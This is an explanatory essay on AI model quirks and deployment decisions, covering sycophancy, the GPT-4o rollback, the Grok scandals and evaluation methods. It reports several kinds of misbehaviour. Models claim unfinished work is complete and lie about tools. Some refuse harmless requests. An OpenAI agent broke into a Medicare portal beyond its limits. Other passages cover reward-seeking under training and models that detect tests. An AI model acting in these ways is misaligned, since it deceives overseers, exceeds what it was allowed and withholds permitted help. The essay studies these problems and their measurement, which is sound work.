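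Greenblatt tried several remedies. The models often ignored an instruction to be thorough and completed only part of an exit checklist. Another remedy was a program that kept the model from stopping until it typed a statement that the work was complete. This helped, but the model sometimes typed the statement when it wasn't true. Splitting the work into smaller tasks and having fresh copies of the model review each one mostly solved the problem, but made the work slower and more bloated.

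Newer models have since replaced both versions of Opus. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear in that time. Those forecasts apply to tasks about as hard for the new models as the original tasks were for the old models. Greenblatt thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on work that even experts find hard to judge.

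### Complaints that Claude has become argumentative

Some users report the opposite of sycophancy. Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, complains in *Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?* that Claude has started to treat conversations as debates. He says it raises irrelevant points about wording, adds caveats about things nobody said and tries to get the last word. According to Cohen, this began with Opus 4.7, eased slightly in Opus 4.8 and became "insufferable" with Claude Fable.

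This is one user's anecdote, and it doesn't show how often the problem happens. Cohen asked Fable and the older Opus 4.6 the same question, then showed Fable's answer to Opus 4.6, which agreed that it was obnoxious. But Opus 4.6 had just answered the question itself, and models used as judges tend to favour their own text. A better test would have people rate answers from both models without knowing which model wrote which.

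Nobody has established a cause. Cohen suggests four possible causes: excessive safety training, a clumsy attempt to reduce sycophancy, too much training data from argumentative forums, and a focus on coding at the expense of conversation. The timing fits the sycophancy explanation, since Opus 4.7 was one of the models that Anthropic trained to resist pushback, but it also fits almost anything else that changed in that version. The explanation is at least plausible, because the accuracy-first prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues tested made Gemini 3.8 Flash colder as well as much less sycophantic.

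### What varied training favours

The goblin habit began with a reward for one personality, whereas overstating how much work is finished could earn a higher score in almost any task where the grader can't check everything. A framework published on December 3, 2026, suggests that the variety of a model's training affects which kind of habit it develops.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward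 and does that, whatever the user asked for.

A simplified calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking, which works in all of them. Training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update makes any behaviour that works in its environment 1% more common. With a single environment, both behaviours grow equally, and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If the updates are split evenly among ten environments, each with its own trick, then each trick gets 100 updates and becomes 2.7 times as common as before. Reward-seeking gets all 1,000 updates and becomes about 21,000 times as common as before, which makes it nearly eight times as common as any of the tricks.

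*Physics of RL*, an earlier post based on a toy model, reached a similar conclusion. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to win, but enough variety could always make up for its initial rarity.

Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Each version was trained on invented documents saying that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result,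 but it shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Neither experiment directly tested the prediction, which would require varying the diversity of training while holding compute fixed.

If the prediction is right, varied training should make narrow quirks such as the goblins rarer and general ones more common. That could leave users worse off. The goblins came from a reward for one personality, and the word was funny enough for people to notice and specific enough for OpenAI to search for. A general habit of making work look finished would appear in every kind of task and be much harder to find.

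### Which of these quirks could be dealbreakers?

The table lists the four habits roughly in order of how much harm each occurrence can do.

| Habit | How often | Harm each time | Could be a dealbreaker for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins | Rare overall, much more common in Nerdy | Very small | A company that needs a formal tone, such as a bank or a funeral director |
| Arguing with the user | Unknown | Small to moderate | People who want conversation, and customer service departments |
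| Sycophancy in personal advice | 9% of guidance conversations, 25% on relationships | Small to severe | A counselling service, or someone deciding whether to leave a partner |
| Overstating finished work | Unknown overall, frequent on long tasks that are hard to check | Severe if someone relies on the report | Anyone who leaves an agent to work alone |

A counselling service could hardly accept a model that is sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships, but a law firm that only needs contract summaries might never encounter the problem. A model's tendency to overstate what it has done matters far more to a researcher who has only its write-up of an experiment to go on than to a programmer whose tests check everything the program is supposed to do.

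The two less harmful habits are also easier to notice. People see a goblin or an argument at once, but may not learn that a report was misleading until weeks later.

The two people who complained at length about Claude both kept using it. Greenblatt built an elaborate system of checklists and reviewers around the models. Cohen preferred the older Sonnet 4.6 for talking about anything human, but used it only occasionally because it was worse at technical work.

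## When has a single behaviour decided whether a model stayed in use?

Companies have withdrawn an update or a feature several times because of one bad behaviour, but have rarely given up a whole model. The best-documented case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

### How OpenAI built and tested the GPT-4o update

In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each one, the company tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, newer data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

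Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company gave no figures, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal takes 4 points off a flattering reply and user feedback adds 3. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user feedback has 30%, flattery lowers a reply's score by 1.9 points. A change that cuts the main signal's weight to 60% still leaves a penalty of 1.2 points, so a test of that change alone would show nothing wrong. Three such changes together cut the weight to 40%, and flattery then raises the score by 0.2 points.

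OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the combined model. The model did generally well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test areas such as maths, coding and personality before release. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress.

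The A/B tests had a different weakness, because OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the training. Any bias towards flattery in those clicks would therefore affect both the training and the test. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

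The only warning came from OpenAI staff who chat with each new model before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks". They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some of them were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. Still, some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to go with the good test results over these impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

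### The rollback

The rollout of the updated model began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them.

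By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly contradicted the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

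This is good evidence that one behaviour can outweigh the benefits of an update, but much weaker evidence that it can outweigh everything else a model does, because the version OpenAI restored could do nearly all the same things. The company also did not wait to see whether users would leave. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and the A/B tests suggested that they liked the new version. OpenAI's managers decided that the fault was unacceptable based on complaints and their own monitoring over a single weekend.

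### Has OpenAI used its launch-blocking rule?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (invented facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on testers' impressions or rough measurements, even when A/B tests looked good. Under this rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced any launch that it blocked for a personality problem since then. The nearest public case is GPT-6 Astra, whose release it slowed in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That concern is about what the model can do rather than how it habitually behaves. *Astra Delayed* (2026), from TensorMax's daily newsletter, also attributed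 a two-week pause in training to misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. If that is right, the case is closer to the rule, but a newsletter item is weak evidence.

OpenAI released Astra in September with a "critical" cyber rating. It limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So even a formal threshold affected the timing and terms of the release but didn't prevent it.

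OpenAI now reports on behaviour at launch. In its safety overview for Astra, it described a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an improvement on April 2025, when nobody measured the relevant fault. But a blocking rule needs a limit on how many flags are acceptable, and a comparison with an older model doesn't set one.

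A known quirk does not always block a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in its coding tool with an instruction not to mention goblins, which seems a reasonable way to handle a harmless habit. More serious faults may have blocked launches without the public knowing, because a company that finds one in testing can retrain the model before announcing it.

A company has more reason to be strict when it can't undo a release. In 2025, OpenAI planned to let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but postponed the release. All Global News' *OpenAI Delays Open Model Release* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." If such a model were sycophantic, it would stay in circulation for as long as people kept their copies.

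### Two features that companies switched off

Google and Apple each responded to a fault by switching off one feature and leaving the rest of the product alone.

In February 2024, about three weeks after Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot, users found that it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including people of colour as Nazi-era German soldiers. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests that clearly should not show a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring images of people in late August 2024, using a newer image model and starting with paying users.

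For six months, Gemini users couldn't get even an ordinary picture of a family at a picnic. Google blocked the good images of people along with the bad ones, presumably because it couldn't reliably separate them. But only images of people were affected, and Gemini could still draw landscapes and answer questions.

In December 2024, an Apple notification summary on the iPhone attributed to the BBC a false headline that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC complained, and more false headlines followed. In January 2025 Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps, but kept them for other apps, such as messages. It brought the suspended summaries back later that year, with a warning that they could change a headline's meaning.

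The false summaries were a dealbreaker for the BBC, whose name appeared on them even though it had not chosen or used the feature. An iPhone owner could open the story and find the mistake in seconds. Users might therefore have rated the summaries as useful overall in a survey that left out those with the strongest reason to object.

Neither company said how often its fault occurred, so we can't tell whether the fault's frequency or a few conspicuous examples prompted the decision. We also can't separate the effect of the fault from that of the publicity. An equally frequent but less embarrassing error might have stayed in both products for months while engineers worked on it.

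### Grok lost some customers and won others

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has had two much more serious scandals and is still in use. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised. It blamed a change to the bot's instructions that had been active for about 16 hours, and said the underlying language model was not at fault. If so, the behaviour was not a quirk in the strict sense.

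Officials reacted in different ways. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's content blocked because it insulted President Erdoğan and others, and Poland's government said it would report xAI to the European Commission. But on 14 July, six days after the posts, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Wired reported in August 2025 that another part of the US government, the General Services Administration (GSA), had dropped a planned deal with xAI after the antisemitic posts. In September the GSA, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, announced an agreement to supply Grok for 42 cents per agency. Price is unlikely to explain this, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already offered their models for $1 per agency and Google for 47 cents.

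The second scandal began in late December 2025, when people used Grok on X to turn photographs of real women, and some of children, into sexualised images. Grok kept carrying out this kind of request, which makes the behaviour closer to a quirk than the July posts were. The images harmed the people in the photographs but gave the users what they had asked for.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines soon followed. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, and the European Commission opened another later in the month. X first restricted image generation to paying users, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The Philippines and Malaysia lifted their blocks before the end of January, and Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February on condition that X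 complied with its rules. On the day Ofcom announced its investigation, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that Grok would operate on the Pentagon's networks.

The three Asian governments treated the fault as a dealbreaker, but only until X offered a remedy. The Pentagon may have seen a fault in public image editing as irrelevant to military work. Political ties between Musk and the US administration may also have mattered more than any judgment of the model.

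### One severe event in Australia

Governments can also react strongly to a single event, even one that does little direct damage. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.

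OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the event, by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff didn't see the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach for nine days. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

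OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, which would enforce standards on every company that wants to offer the most advanced models in Australia (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). Companies would have to report incidents rapidly or face financial penalties. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

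Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" but said that similar incidents elsewhere might be more serious. A tester who scored the breach by the damage it did would therefore give it a low loss, and it might barely affect even a measure of the worst outcomes. The government was responding to what such an agent could have done, and to OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach.

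The outcome also differed from those of GPT-4o, Gemini and Apple's summaries, which each had a faulty part that the company could remove. The Medicare agent was an internal system, so Australia had no public product to ban, and the government proposed rules for the whole industry instead. ChatGPT remained available to Australians throughout.

The Medicare breach may not have been a one-off accident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists similar behaviour by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also cites 19 unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. If agents tend to overstep their limits when a task is difficult and safeguards are weak, the breach was one instance of a habit that appears under those conditions. Deployers would then gain more from testing agents under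 the same conditions than from waiting for the next unusual event.

### Quirks that people put up with

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's main model, and many users demanded the old one back. Sam Altman admitted that the company had mishandled the change, according to BitDegree's *Sam Altman Admits GPT-5 Rollout Failed, Pins Hopes on GPT-6*. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The restored model was still known for its warmth and flattery, though it was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

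These users were willing to pay for a model with a well-known quirk even though a more capable one was available, so neither price nor capability explains their choice. Some of them probably liked the quirk, as people in experiments on sycophantic advice often do. But they also had other complaints. One commenter in a forum thread started by Newgas thought much of the problem was OpenAI's botched launch, which left people with lower usage limits and worse models. The commenter still believed OpenAI had reduced sycophancy and received many complaints for it.

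The protest may also have made this group look larger than it was. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates demand somewhat, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and paying users had to select it themselves.

Price probably mattered more than censorship for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. R1 avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or repeated the Chinese government's position on them. This was widely known within days, yet DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Developers could use R1 for about one twenty-seventh of the price of OpenAI's o1, which had similar scores on many reasoning tests. Someone who wanted help with code might never encounter the censorship. The weights were also public, so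 anyone who objected could retrain the model, as the search company Perplexity did a month later. Several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices, but mainly over data security.

The simplest explanation for why users tolerate invented facts, the most common fault, is that every leading model sometimes produces them, so users have no alternative. The same applies in part to sycophancy, since all eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions more often than people did. A fault that every model shares can put someone off AI altogether, but it can't decide which model they choose. If one developer removed such a fault, users might quickly stop tolerating it in other models.

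### Which cases become public

A reversal comes with an announcement and an apology, while a fault that everyone tolerates usually gets no news coverage. Suppose models have 1,000 noticeable quirks and companies reverse 10 of them. If journalists report all 10 reversals but only 1% of the 990 tolerated quirks, about half of their 20 or so stories will end in a reversal. A reader who relied on those stories would estimate the chance of reversal at 50%, when it is 1%.

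Databases of AI incidents can have the same bias. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says the outage did not count as an incident because it caused no injury, violation of rights or comparable harm. By that standard, an annoying verbal habit wouldn't count either, however many people it bothered.

Outsiders learn about events inside a company largely from what it chooses to publish. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German wiki site until after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, the company began publishing reports of misaligned behaviour whether or not it had explained or fixed the problem. This should reveal more unresolved faults, but an analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning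 new AI behavior* (2026) points out that the process is still "internal and voluntary".

The public record is also biased in the other direction, because it misses dealbreakers that nobody reports. A bank that tries a model, finds that it flatters customers and buys a different one has no reason to tell anyone, and neither does a person who cancels a subscription after one made-up reference. Such cases may be the most common dealbreakers. Buyers' own records would be much better evidence than another list of scandals if they showed every model a company had tried, which faults it found in each and which models it was still using a year later.

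## How can an evaluation find and score the worst habit?

To find a model's worst habit, a tester has to discover which habits the model has, estimate how often each one occurs, and decide which is worst. These tasks need different tools, because a search that is good at finding strange behaviour can't show how common it is, and a tool that measures frequency only works once someone has described the habit. Ranking the habits is difficult because the worst score in a long list is partly due to chance.

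### Searching for habits that nobody has named

OpenAI found ChatGPT's goblin habit partly by luck, but developers can also search more systematically. Anthropic's Petri uses one AI model to hold varied conversations with another, and people then read the transcripts where something worrying happened. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made its tests harder for a model to detect.

An evaluation can also compare models with each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as fairness to poor customers and a company's profits. Twelve models answered, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured a value. The team called a model an outlier on a request if its score differed significantly from those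 of at least nine of the other eleven. Grok 4 was an outlier most often, and it was more likely than the others to answer requests they treated as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second because it sometimes refused harmless requests.

A tester can find a quirk without having a name for it by comparing a model with others, but only if most of the others lack the quirk. Sycophancy would look normal in a comparison of the eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested, because all of them were sycophantic. To find a shared habit, a tester has to compare the models with people or with a written standard.

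### Measuring a named habit in invented conversations

Once a tester can describe a habit, Anthropic's Bloom can estimate how readily a model shows it. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it. Petri can rewind a conversation and try a different message, so the number of failures it finds depends partly on how extensively it searches. Bloom writes many separate scenarios and runs each one without rewinding.

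In Bloom, a model reads the tester's description of a behaviour and works out what to look for. It then invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, each with its own user and setting, and plays the user and any software tools in the conversations that follow. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

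The team measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour. One behaviour was delusional sycophancy, in which a model goes along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. To check the method, the team also used system prompts to give models ten quirks, then compared them with the same models without the prompts. Bloom distinguished the prompted models from the unprompted ones for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the unprompted model already showed about as often as the prompted one.

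Because Bloom tries to provoke the habit, an elicitation rate of 40% doesn't mean that users will see it in 40% of their conversations. The rate is more useful for comparing models, although the comparison depends on Bloom's settings. In tests of whether models favour their own work when judging, the team measured how well the rankings of four Claude models agreed across settings, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.66 when the number of example transcripts varied, but only 0.38 when the evaluator's reasoning effort varied. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every version, but the order of the other three varied, so Bloom could identify the best of the four more reliably than the worst.

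Bloom can also miss rare habits. If a behaviour appears in 1% of scenarios, a set of 100 conversations has a 37% chance of missing it. Gupta and colleagues add that Bloom is a poor fit for anything the judge would have to verify, such as whether a model really finished a task. It is therefore poorly suited to detecting overstated reports, one of the most damaging habits in the earlier examples.

### Measuring habits in real conversations

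*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests an unreleased model on real conversations. OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and a judge model counts 20 known kinds. After the release, OpenAI runs the same judge on real replies to check how well the earlier counts predicted the model's behaviour.

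The team tested this on four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. It fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the release but before looking at the results. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
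| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Reinforcing delusional or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, which is accurate enough to separate a common habit from a rare one but not to pick the worst. The forecast ranked concealing uncertainty first and fabricating facts fourth, but fabricating facts was the most common. Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have put the top three in the right order.

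Simulation is more useful for spotting changes. It predicted the tripling of lies about tools almost exactly, while someone who assumed no change would have missed it. Across all 20 categories, the simulation beat the assumption of no change in only 11 and was no better on average. But it did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their biggest errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

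Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the audit can discover new habits, though it is only one case and the behaviour was fairly common. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the team later ran the audit on a simulation of that launch, the results showed that OpenAI could have caught the habit beforehand.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The figure for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test should therefore have less opportunity to do so in this kind of evaluation.

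The choice of conversations limits which habits the simulation can find. The main study excluded business accounts, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so it would miss a habit that appears only when someone uploads a contract. The 20 categories include encouraging emotional dependence, but not sycophancy in general. The rates are averages over all the sampled traffic, so they would hide a habit like Claude's sycophancy about relationships unless someone broke the results down by subject.

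Researchers outside OpenAI can use a weaker version. The team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What no failures in a test can prove

If a test of 200 prompts finds no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero. When the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

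upper 95% limit ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

If a model shows no failures in 200 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. With 10,000 trials the limit falls to 0.03%, which could still mean 30,000 failures a day on a service that answers 100 million queries a day. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million queries, a tester would need about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent of each other, so 200 rewordings of one question don't count as 200 trials.

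The limit is weaker when a tester checks many traits. Suppose a tester checks a model for 50 traits, using 200 prompts for each, and finds no failures. The 1.5% limit holds for any one trait chosen in advance. To be 95% confident about all 50 at once, the tester has to allow each trait only a fiftieth of the 5% risk of error, which raises the limit to about 3.4%.

Williams and colleagues made a similar allowance when they audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times. On those assumptions, they could rule out any new habit that appeared in more than about one in 35,000 replies. A habit just below that rate would still appear nearly 3,000 times a day if the model gave 100 million replies a day. Simulating conversations may not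 reveal rarer failures either, since even a million would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

The 3/n rule can mislead people who use it to rank models. Suppose model A has no failures in 100 trials and model B has two in 1,000. If a tester gives A its upper limit, 3%, and B its observed rate, 0.2%, A looks 15 times worse even though it never failed. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods like this. Williams and colleagues use the same formula for every count, adding 0.5 to the number of failures and 1 to the number of trials. That gives A 0.5% and B 0.25%, a gap that reflects how little anyone knows about A. Testing both models on the same number of prompts would be better still.

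### Sampling from a worse version of the model

Direct testing is inefficient when a behaviour is rare, because nearly every reply is fine. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sample from an altered version of the model in which the behaviour is more common, then correct for the alteration. Statisticians call this technique importance sampling.

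For sycophancy, the altered version comes from the model's internal activity. The researchers compare its average activity on sycophantic and ordinary replies, then add some of the difference while the model writes, which pushes it towards sycophancy. A judge marks each reply as sycophantic (h = 1) or not (h = 0). The estimated chance that the original model gives a sycophantic reply to a question c is

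Q(c) = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)] × h(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to x_k are the k sampled replies, p is the probability that the original model would write a given reply, and q is the probability that the altered version would. The correction is the ratio p/q, which gives little weight to a reply that the altered version writes often but the original would hardly ever write.

Suppose the altered version writes 200 replies and 100 of them are sycophantic. If each of those is 500 times less likely under the original model, each has a weight of 1/500. The weights add up to 0.2, and dividing by 200 gives 0.001, so the original model is sycophantic about once in 1,000 replies to that question. A tester who took 200 replies from the original model instead would have an 82% chance of seeing no sycophancy.

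The method works best when the altered version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original's rare sycophancy consists of omissions but the altered version gives excessive praise, few samples will resemble the original's sycophantic replies, and the estimate will be unreliable. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing how strongly to alter the model and blending the altered version with the original.

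They tested the method on sycophancy and hallucination in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they used 20 innocent but leading questions and compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per question. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped most with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions. Across all their benchmarks, they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for a similar estimate.

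Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. Angell and colleagues gave both models 313 harmful requests and counted how many got at least one harmful answer. Llama looked safer at first, but Qwen did after 1,000 attempts per request. After 10,000 attempts, Llama had given a harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

This count is pass@k with harmful answers in place of successes, so it favours a model whose failures are concentrated on a few requests. The ranking after a few attempts matters more if most people ask once, but if someone can keep trying, the ranking after thousands matters more.

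These were small open models that answered single questions without extended reasoning. The method requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or ChatGPT, although the developers could. The estimates also depend on how a question is worded. When the team reworded the harmful requests without trying to trick the model, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude.

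### From a small test to millions of users

Testers can also extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each prompt is to produce a bad reply, rather than whether it produced one on a single attempt, and then looks at how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows.

They found that if p is the probability of a bad reply to the riskiest prompt in a group, −ln(p) tends to shrink by the same factor each time the group becomes ten times larger. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 0.01% chance of a bad reply and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln(p) has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, which is three quarters of its earlier value. If it keeps shrinking by that factor, the chance is about 0.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 2% for the riskiest of 100,000. The team fits this trend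 to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

One of their experiments used system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in fields such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, give it more power. Forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest ones.

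In experiments on whether people could misuse a model, the team used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 prompts would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. That is useful as a warning, but too imprecise to show which of two similar models is safer, since a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The team tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, while 1,000 test prompts and 100 million daily queries are five apart. The team also kept the kind of prompt the same, although real users change what they ask once they learn what a new model can do.

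Eshra and colleagues instead searched for rare failures in stages. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for replies that run on for thousands of tokens. They started with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 that got the longest replies. They then made small changes to those prompts to produce 900 more whose replies were at least as long as the shortest of the 100, and repeated the process. Each stage kept the tenth of prompts with the longest replies, so the probability of getting a reply long enough to reach a given stage was a tenth of the probability for the stage before.

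For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first group of replies exceeded 878 tokens. In the next two groups, the longest tenth exceeded 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last group, 33.5% of replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability that a random prompt gets a reply that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The search took 3,700 replies. The same number of replies to random prompts would have included about one that long, too few for a useful estimate.

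The figure applies only to the test prompts, each a string of 40 tokens that the method picks from a language model's vocabulary. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, so they clearly differ from ordinary requests. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are "not estimates of deployment prevalence".

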